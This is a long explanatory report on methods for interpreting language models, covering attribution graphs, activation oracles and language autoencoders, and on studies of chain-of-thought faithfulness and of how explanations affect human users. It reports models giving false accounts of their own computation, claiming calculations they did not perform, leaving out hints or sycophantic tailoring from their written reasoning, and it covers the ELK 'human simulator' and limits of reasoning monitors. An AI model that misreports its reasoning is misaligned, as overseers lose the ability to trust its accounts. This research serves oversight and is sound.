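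A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers called MLPs, which process the information at each token. A unit in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling these units works badly. The researchers instead train a substitute for the MLPs, made of units called *features*. They train it to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with as few active features as possible, so that each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The largest substitute for this model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at each token. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts.

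The researchers get a closer match by adjusting the substitute for each prompt. They add the substitute's errors back in as fixed numbers and hold the attention patterns at the original model's values. The substitute then produces exactly the same output as the original model for that prompt, although it may reach that output in a different way.

These fixed values also make it easy to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. The contribution is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the graph shows it as an arrow. Suppose a "Digital" feature with activation 4 connects to a "say D" feature with strength 0.5, and another feature with activation 3 connects to it with strength −0.2. They contribute 2 and −0.6, for a total of 1.4. The "say D" feature becomes active if its total input is above a threshold.

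Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the features and arrows that have little influence on the output. Lighter pruning keeps more of the explanation but leaves more to read. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. For another acronym, the default setting produced a graph with 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, while a lighter setting produced one with 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

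Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so researchers put them in one box. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none could produce all the groups they needed. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it, the tokens it makes more likely and its neighbours in the graph. In the finished diagram, boxes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to boxes for saying D, A and G in the right positions, and these lead to "say DAG".

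The diagram is still a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers reversed the activations of all the features in a box while running the original model. Doing this to "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA", as expected from the arrows. The test is coarse because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In a broader check, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

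### What the graph leaves out

The substitute's errors appear in the graph as nodes with arrows leading out but none leading in. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, paths from the input through features scored 0.61 out of 1, and the rest of the influence came from errors. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, they could not trace why the model refused, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors.

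The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph traces this answer to an active feature for text following "(b)", but it does not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because the crucial step was in the attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of these patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a way to trace the causes of attention without a substitute model.

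The displays also omit inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion study of Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published examples are successes, so they make the method look more dependable than it is.

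### Reading a graph on screen

Researchers read the graphs in a web browser. Clicking on a node shows texts that activate its feature, highlighted by activation strength, and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Readers can follow arrows between nodes and group nodes into boxes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free code library, *circuit-tracer*, and a public viewer on the website Neuronpedia. Users of the library can also set a feature to any value and see how this affects the model's output. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work.

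A reader who doubts a feature's label, such as "say D", can read the examples behind it, then switch the feature off to test the label. This takes patience, because a graph explaining a single token often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, even after pruning.

### Training a model to describe activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder symbols and a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own vector h:

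h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector always has the same length as the oracle's own vector. The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of nearby words.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the internals. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports accuracies between 17% and 65% for four oracles on the same kind of task.

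The oracles' stated confidence did not show whether their answers were right. One gave 100% confidence for both a correct and an incorrect guess about the secret word "blue". Torrielli and colleagues got a much better measure by asking the question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. It appeared 75% of the time for the correct guess and 10% for the incorrect one. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left only 19% of cases with an answer.

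*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a model's activations into a readable list of concepts before answering questions about them. An encoder picks the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts at each token, and a decoder answers using only these. The encoder does not receive the question, so it cannot choose concepts to suit a particular answer. The researchers tested the system on a model that gives dangerous instructions when a user presents them as part of a dream. The decoder recognised the harmful action in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for every other method they tried. With a different trick, removing the list more than tripled the decoder's success, so the list can lose important information.

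All of these systems depend on questions. A *natural language autoencoder* writes a description without one, which helps when researchers do not know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation vector h into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. The training rewards texts that make ĥ close to h. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

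FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An autoencoder that always guessed the average activation, h̄, would score 0, and one that reconstructed activations perfectly would score 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A reader can also test a description by editing it and seeing how the model's output changes. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, but it shows that the description captured something the model used.

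### How reliable the labels are

Researchers commonly score a feature's label by giving it to another model, which predicts where the feature will be active in new texts. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. It measures how well the label fits the texts that activate the feature, but it is weak evidence of what the feature does in the model.

A label can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. There was none, so any feature labelled "say during" would be inactive on at least one of the twelve. They also mislabelled several features for addition, a task where they could check every case.

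In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues extracted features from language models with random weights, and automatic scoring rated them about as interpretable as features from trained models. A random network still responds differently to different words, so some of its features will have simple descriptions. Label scores therefore can't establish that a feature is part of something the model has learned, and researchers still need interventions to test that.

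A concept's label can easily seem to confirm an explanation, as in an example from Huang and colleagues. When they asked their decoder why a model refused harmful requests, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that began "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts". They treat this as independent support. But a concept that responds to full stops might be active on almost any prompt, so the support would be much stronger if the concept were rarely active on harmless prompts.

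Descriptions from natural language autoencoders contain many more specific claims, and most fail a simple check. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. One judge model used only the descriptions to identify properties of the original text and pick its continuation from ten candidates. Another compared the descriptions' claims with the text.

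| Model described | Text properties identified | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Some of the unsupported claims may be correct, since a model can infer things that a text does not state. Others are false. One text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description from one of Lek and colleagues' own autoencoders gave his name as both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

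A false detail can still help the reconstructor. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention, but the name still indicated Korean dynastic history. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, which it can do while describing the activation wrongly. The evidence supports this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to reliably check any single claim. They advise readers to look for general themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

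More training does not reliably improve the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that every measure improved early on, but that descriptions later became less informative about how a model had solved a mathematics problem. A short final phase that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but applying this reward throughout training made them vague. The autoencoders also have a serious weakness as a way to explain why a model did something. In a study that Bazzani and Mossing cite, several ways of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

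### From a readout to a tested finding

An unreliable description of a model's internal computation can still suggest something worth testing. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

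Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This finding holds even if the descriptions are inaccurate, because anyone with access to the data can check it. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they caused the fault.

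*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines Pleiades, a Prima Mente model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which Goodfire presents as a new kind of marker for the disease. They then built a simple classifier based on fragment length, which also worked on a separate group of patients. As in the retinal study, the researchers turned what they saw in the model into a hypothesis that they could test without it. The result supports fragment length as a sign of the disease but does not explain why the disease would affect it.

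### Results with no human solution

In most tests of these displays, the researchers already have the correct answer, such as the secret word or the original text. For a superhuman proof or move, there may be no human solution to compare with the model's.

Researchers can still test an explanation by intervening on the model. If a graph suggests that one feature led AlphaGo to play on the fifth line, a researcher can predict what it would play without that feature, then remove the feature and run the model. A correct prediction would support this account of how AlphaGo chose the move, but it would not show that the move was good or give a player a reason to repeat it.

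Labels are a harder problem because they use human vocabulary. The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder is first trained on another model's summaries of mostly ordinary text, so it may well describe an unfamiliar idea as the nearest familiar one. Its description could then be fluent and partly correct but omit what is new. It would be safer to leave a feature that represents an unfamiliar idea unnamed and collect examples that activate it, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's concepts.

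The computation required also limits how much anyone can examine. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. If the compact edition of the Riemann proof has ten tokens per line, describing all of it would take about 380 million tokens. A mathematician would have to choose a few places, such as the hard estimate about sums over primes. The finished code may also be the wrong place to look, because Claude may have found the key idea much earlier, while searching for the proof. Studying that moment would require the search records and access to the model that did the search.

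## When a human-sounding account misdescribes the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out any working. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it correctly shows why the answer is 95.

An attribution graph showed a different method. One group of features estimated the sum as near 92. Another group used only the two numbers' last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found the same features active in the conversation where Haiku later described carrying the 1.

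The researchers also tested the last-digit step in journal citations, where Haiku uses the same feature to work out the year. Volume 36 of *Polymer*, counting from 1959, appeared in 1995. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", Haiku's answer changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Haiku learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add internally without such examples. The false explanation didn't matter to a reader who only wanted to check the sum, but it misled anyone who wanted to know how Haiku adds, and it sounded so ordinary that few people would have questioned it.

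### An argument for expecting false accounts

The example suggests a general argument:

1. A model's process includes steps that have no human counterpart.
2. Readers accept accounts in terms they already use.
3. The explanations that survive are the ones readers accept.
4. Accepted explanations will therefore tend to be false or incomplete.

Any account short enough to read leaves something out, so human-sounding accounts will be incomplete, but it is harder to show that they will be false. An account in familiar terms can describe the familiar steps accurately and omit the others. It becomes false only when it replaces the omitted steps with something that did not happen, as Haiku's account did with the carried 1.

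### How unfamiliar the steps are

Even Haiku's addition is partly human, because the last-digit step relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, which most people use too. Other examples from Lindsey and colleagues look more human. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with California features, it produced "Sacramento". Another prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain. Haiku activated features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name, and suggested asking about disturbed vision, a warning sign of the condition.

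An account in ordinary words would describe the main steps correctly in both cases. But both are examples that the researchers managed to interpret, so they probably make the typical step look more human than it is.

The chess study by Lomasov and colleagues measured this more systematically. Their network, a transformer like those behind language models, plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers used positions that experts had labelled with one of six ideas to train *probes*, simple classifiers meant to recognise an idea from the network's activations. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18, which is not far above guessing if half the positions contain the idea.

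The researchers describe the later layers as increasingly alien, but probes can't establish that. A high probe score shows that the activations contain enough information to recognise an idea, but the network may not use that information. Early layers are also close to the raw board, so the probe could work out a good deal itself. A low score in the last layers, which choose the move, may mean only that they have discarded human ideas the network used earlier.

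Lomasov and colleagues also used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are no help. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse there. For knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in enemy territory), the best probe's score fell from 84% to 72%. The researchers infer that the network had memorised patterns instead of learning the general ideas. However, the probes had not seen Chess960 in training either, so the drop may be due to the probes and not the network. Probes trained on Chess960 did no better overall, but they had only 40 training positions per idea.

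People can also learn a concept that the model has and they lack, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles seem to have done. But nobody found a good description of what the grandmasters had learned, so a writer would still have no accurate name for it.

### Stories that experts accept

Readers seem willing to accept explanations in terms they already use. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did so. These readers were researchers, so inexperience doesn't fully explain why they accepted the written reasoning.

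Experts also make up such accounts themselves, as AlphaGo's designers may have done when they guessed at its plan for move 37. The Gradient's 2022 article *Reading the Tea Leaves* gives a clearer case in an interview with chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler. Sadler, who co-wrote a book about AlphaZero's games, recalled how Peter Heine Nielsen, an assistant to world champion Magnus Carlsen, had explained an idea from Carlsen's team: "We thought of AlphaZero and came up with this idea". The team had reasoned that because AlphaZero liked one thing, it might like another.

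Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play that way, but he was impressed that people could make a connection where there was none. Although the team's account of AlphaZero was unfounded, it gave them a new idea for their own chess. That may satisfy a player, but it would not satisfy an engineer looking for a fault in the program.

An account can also describe a real part of a program but miss what determined the move. Older versions of the chess engine Stockfish scored positions with a handwritten formula that used familiar factors such as king safety. Sadler says that much of what this formula suggested at first was wrong, and that the search corrected it. An explanation that cited king safety would describe the formula accurately, but the engine's strength came from examining millions of positions.

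Strong players do not accept every explanation given in chess terms. According to Sadler, the program DecodeChess, which turns Stockfish's output into ordinary language, gives one very good insight mixed with about fifty irrelevant ones. A grandmaster can reject the fifty because they don't fit the position on the board, but can't use the position to detect a sensible remark that is false about the engine.

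### What training can select for

Readers' acceptance influences which explanations persist. Training on people's ratings can raise approval without raising accuracy. Afroogh and colleagues write that the US defence research agency DARPA, whose 2016 programme turned explainable AI into a formal field, made users' trust its central objective. A false explanation can meet that objective if people trust it.

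*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how an obvious remedy, rewarding explanations for being true, could fail even with careful graders. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. Some complicated sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To forecast that picture, the predictor must take the tampering into account, so it should contain the information that the diamond is gone. A second part, the *reporter*, is meant to use that information to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there.

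People train the reporter on simple cases in which they know what happened. Two very different reporters could do equally well:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- A *human simulator* takes the forecast video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

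In the simple cases people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give identical answers and the training data cannot be used to tell them apart. But if a thief tampers with the camera in a way no viewer could detect, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

Mistakes by the graders make the problem worse. If they mislabel ten of 1,000 cases, the translator's answers will differ from those ten labels while the simulator's will match all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

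A model that learns to explain Go moves from examples that professionals understand could become a translator, which reports what the Go network found in the position, or a simulator, which reports what a professional would think of the move. Their explanations would differ only on moves like AlphaGo's move 37, which professional commentators first took for a mistake.

This shows that training could fail, but not that it usually does. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, though they find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor has already computed what is happening. But proposed safeguards have had gaps. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A simulator could still earn the reward by using that state as a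 source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

Haiku explains its addition as a person would, so its account is what a human simulator would produce. But the predictor must contain the information about the diamond, whereas Haiku may have no information about its own method of adding that it could translate.

### How often written reasoning omits a cause

Researchers can measure how often a chain of thought leaves out something that affected the model's answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and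 DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints, because such hints are artificial. They asked whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films, it gave one film different dates depending on the order of the films in the question.

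The researchers suspect that the models were biased towards one answer and then produced facts to fit it. As evidence, they report that activations partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began. They concede that a change of wording may instead lead a model to recall different facts, in which case the reasoning would be mistaken but still faithful.

In March 2026 Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and in 69.7% of these cases the reasoning included an acknowledgement of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

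However, the rates depend heavily on the method used to identify acknowledgements. Young's main method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method counted any telltale phrase, such as a mention of the professor, as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
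|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The choice of judge may also explain much of the apparent improvement since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found for it. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication with 30 models, also found a much higher rate for R1, but the rate came close to the original figure when an older model, Claude 3 Opus, was the judge. Young's hints were also more explicit than the original ones, so these percentages do not establish a trend.

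The replication's comparison between right and wrong hints is more informative. All 30 models acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points without the questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly unaided. Perhaps a model given the right answer can more easily find a sound argument for it and leave out the hint. If so, good arguments for correct results may be especially poor evidence of how a model reached them.

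Readers often see less than the judges did. Young searched for keywords and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint, but they were asked only to select an answer, so they may have had no reason to repeat it. Many newer models show only a summary of their reasoning, which can leave out still more.

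Disclosure also depends on how the information reaches the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about a user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue indicates the user's politics. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrives either in the user's message or through a tool call. Among answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Merely mentioning the preference did not count.

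Every model stated such a decision less often when it had to infer the preference, and also when the cue came through a tool rather than a message. The drop with tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. The drop with tools is worrying for superhuman results, because an AI agent working on a proof or an experiment gets much of its information through them.

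### When a model needs its written reasoning

A model can use most of these hints without writing anything down, so its written reasoning need not mention them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that written reasoning should be more informative when a model needs it as a scratchpad. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase, so a model had to count 54 characters to reach 4,056. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model had at most a 1% chance of solving it without any.

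Among 21,272 attempts with such clues, METR found only three in which a model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the main steps of working it out. This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests, because a model could misstate where a calculation came from and still pass by writing it out. When METR required the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

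The looser standard is still useful for detecting when a model has used a clue. A second model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the attempts that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. METR had prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made them more likely than usual to mention them in their reasoning.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found an important limit to METR's argument. They asked small language models to diagnose thyroid patients, choosing among ten conditions on the basis of 22 facts. They concentrated on cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without reasoning. For each fact, they measured the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact in the prompt (p₁) and without it (p₀), and calculated:

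R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it does not. R is then (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. A faithful model would use the patient's sex in its reasoning for at least 20% of those answers.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's written reasoning almost never used either.

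The researchers took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and added this fact only once the model had settled on an answer. The fact then had about 7% of its usual effect, so most of its influence must have come through the reasoning, perhaps by making the model give more weight to one laboratory result than another. A reader could find every written step sensible and still not learn why the model took those steps rather than others.

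These results are compatible with METR's. A clue that takes several steps to solve needs its own sustained stretch of reasoning, while a patient's sex can slightly affect many steps. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to be reliable only for things that need a sustained stretch, but they have not tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. If they are right, a model's written reasoning during a search for a proof would probably include its calculations but might not show why it chose one approach over another.

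### Testing an account

Changing the input, as in the hint and thyroid experiments, gives good evidence about a particular cause, but only if someone has thought of that cause. It also gives little evidence about cases where the answer stays the same. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answers in 67–76% of cases, and that earlier work had counted all of these as faithful. Many models did not mention the misleading cue in these cases, but this omission is hard to interpret because the cue may not have influenced them.

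Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four ways that Lanham and colleagues did this: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing the text, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces the reasoning, the model did not need the reasoning. But a model can depend on its reasoning and still leave out an important influence, as Qwen3-8B did with the patient's sex.

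Examining and altering a model's internals can show whether an account like Haiku's carried 1 is true. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives more examples. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its features included the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. In some cases it had a hint about the answer and worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

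Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because these methods capture only a fraction of what a model does. Anthropic says they also take a few hours of work for a prompt of a few dozen words. Even a successful intervention can be a less independent test than it appears. Lindsey and colleagues hold some activations at fixed values, which guarantees that part of the result will agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

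Another test uses the account to predict how the model will answer a changed question. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a version that changes the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning. If the stated reason for a diagnosis is a high hormone level, lowering that level should change the diagnosis.

However, two methods can lead to the same predictions. Haiku's claim that it carries the 1 would pass this test on every sum it gets right, so only its mistakes could distinguish the two methods. Forgetting to carry causes errors only in sums that require carrying, whereas a bad estimate could make the answer to any sum wrong by ten.

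Prediction is useful for testing accounts of superhuman outputs because nobody needs to know the right answer or find the account convincing. The model's behaviour on the changed question shows whether the prediction was correct. *Position* suggests training models on such tests, which would select explanations by how well they predict behaviour rather than by whether readers accept them. This training would also avoid the labelling mistakes that favour a human simulator, but it could correct only errors that lead to a wrong prediction.

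## Testing explanations with people

An account of a model can be true, and can even predict the model's answers, without helping the person who reads it. Researchers therefore have to try explanations out on readers, and they can measure at least six things:

- Liking: readers rate the explanation as clear, satisfying or useful.
- Confidence: readers report how sure they are of an answer.
- Predicting the model: readers guess what the model will answer to a new question.
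- Catching errors: readers reject the model's advice when it is wrong.
- Better decisions: readers get more answers right with explained advice than with unexplained advice.
- Skill on new cases: readers later do better on cases they have not seen, without the model's help.

A reader can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, someone who can predict all of a model's answers, including the wrong ones, may still not know which are wrong.

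### Liking and confidence

Ratings are easy to collect, but they can rise even when people's accuracy does not. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, with advice from an AI system. Some people saw only the system's answer and its confidence, and 45% of them rated its help as useful. Others also saw explanations based on a test-preparation book. In this group, 63% rated the help as useful, but the group answered no more accurately than the first.

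The redrawn charts that Nuthalapati and colleagues tested also struck 84% of participants as very helpful, although people still missed many errors.

Different ratings of the same explanations can even conflict. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-up explanations from a model that identifies birds. Participants clearly preferred pictures with pop-up labels to plain ones, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the two. The chess players who mildly preferred BinProp's explanations may also have learned nothing more from them.

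People's confidence is also a poor measure of whether an explanation helps them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, but it would be no more justified.

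Some participants had been right until a persuasive detail in the explanation changed their minds. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

An explanation's length and tone also affect people's confidence in a model's answers. According to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opening such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), when people who checked facts with a model's help were wrong, their confidence still averaged more than 0.6 out of 1.

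*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which two kinds of explanation had no detectable effect on participants' confidence. Confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy. Without explanations, it averaged 5.86 out of 7 when the AI's advice was right and 5.70 when the advice was wrong.

### How accuracy can rise while error-catching collapses

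Better decisions are much stronger evidence than ratings, but they can also mislead. Suppose an AI system advises people on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 90. Users who reject its advice give the opposite answer. Without explanations, users accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice.

| Invented example | Right advice accepted, of 90 | Wrong advice rejected, of 10 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
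|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| With explanations | 85.5 | 1 | 86.5 |
| Accepting everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |

(The half is an average over many users.)

A researcher who measured only accuracy would report a gain of 9.5 percentage points. But the users now catch one error in ten instead of five in ten, and they would be even more accurate if they accepted everything. The explanations have made them more compliant and less able to tell good advice from bad, so the gap between their acceptance rates for the two has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 5.

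In general, if the advice is right in a share p of cases, and users accept a share a of right advice and b of wrong advice, then:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

This formula also shows that the gain depends on how often the system is right. If the same users, with the same habits, move to harder cases on which the system is right only 60% of the time, their accuracy is 68% without explanations and 61% with them. In this example, explanations raise accuracy only if the system is right on more than about 73% of cases.

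Users outperform the system only if the errors they catch outnumber the correct answers they reject. In the example, users without explanations catch five errors but reject 18 correct answers. If they still caught five, they would have to accept more than 94% of the correct answers to get more than 90 right.

Appropriate reliance, as defined at the start, depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this *outcome-graded* reliance and object that nobody can apply the definition when making the decision. Two loan applicants may look identical and receive the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. By this definition, a bank that followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately in only one case.

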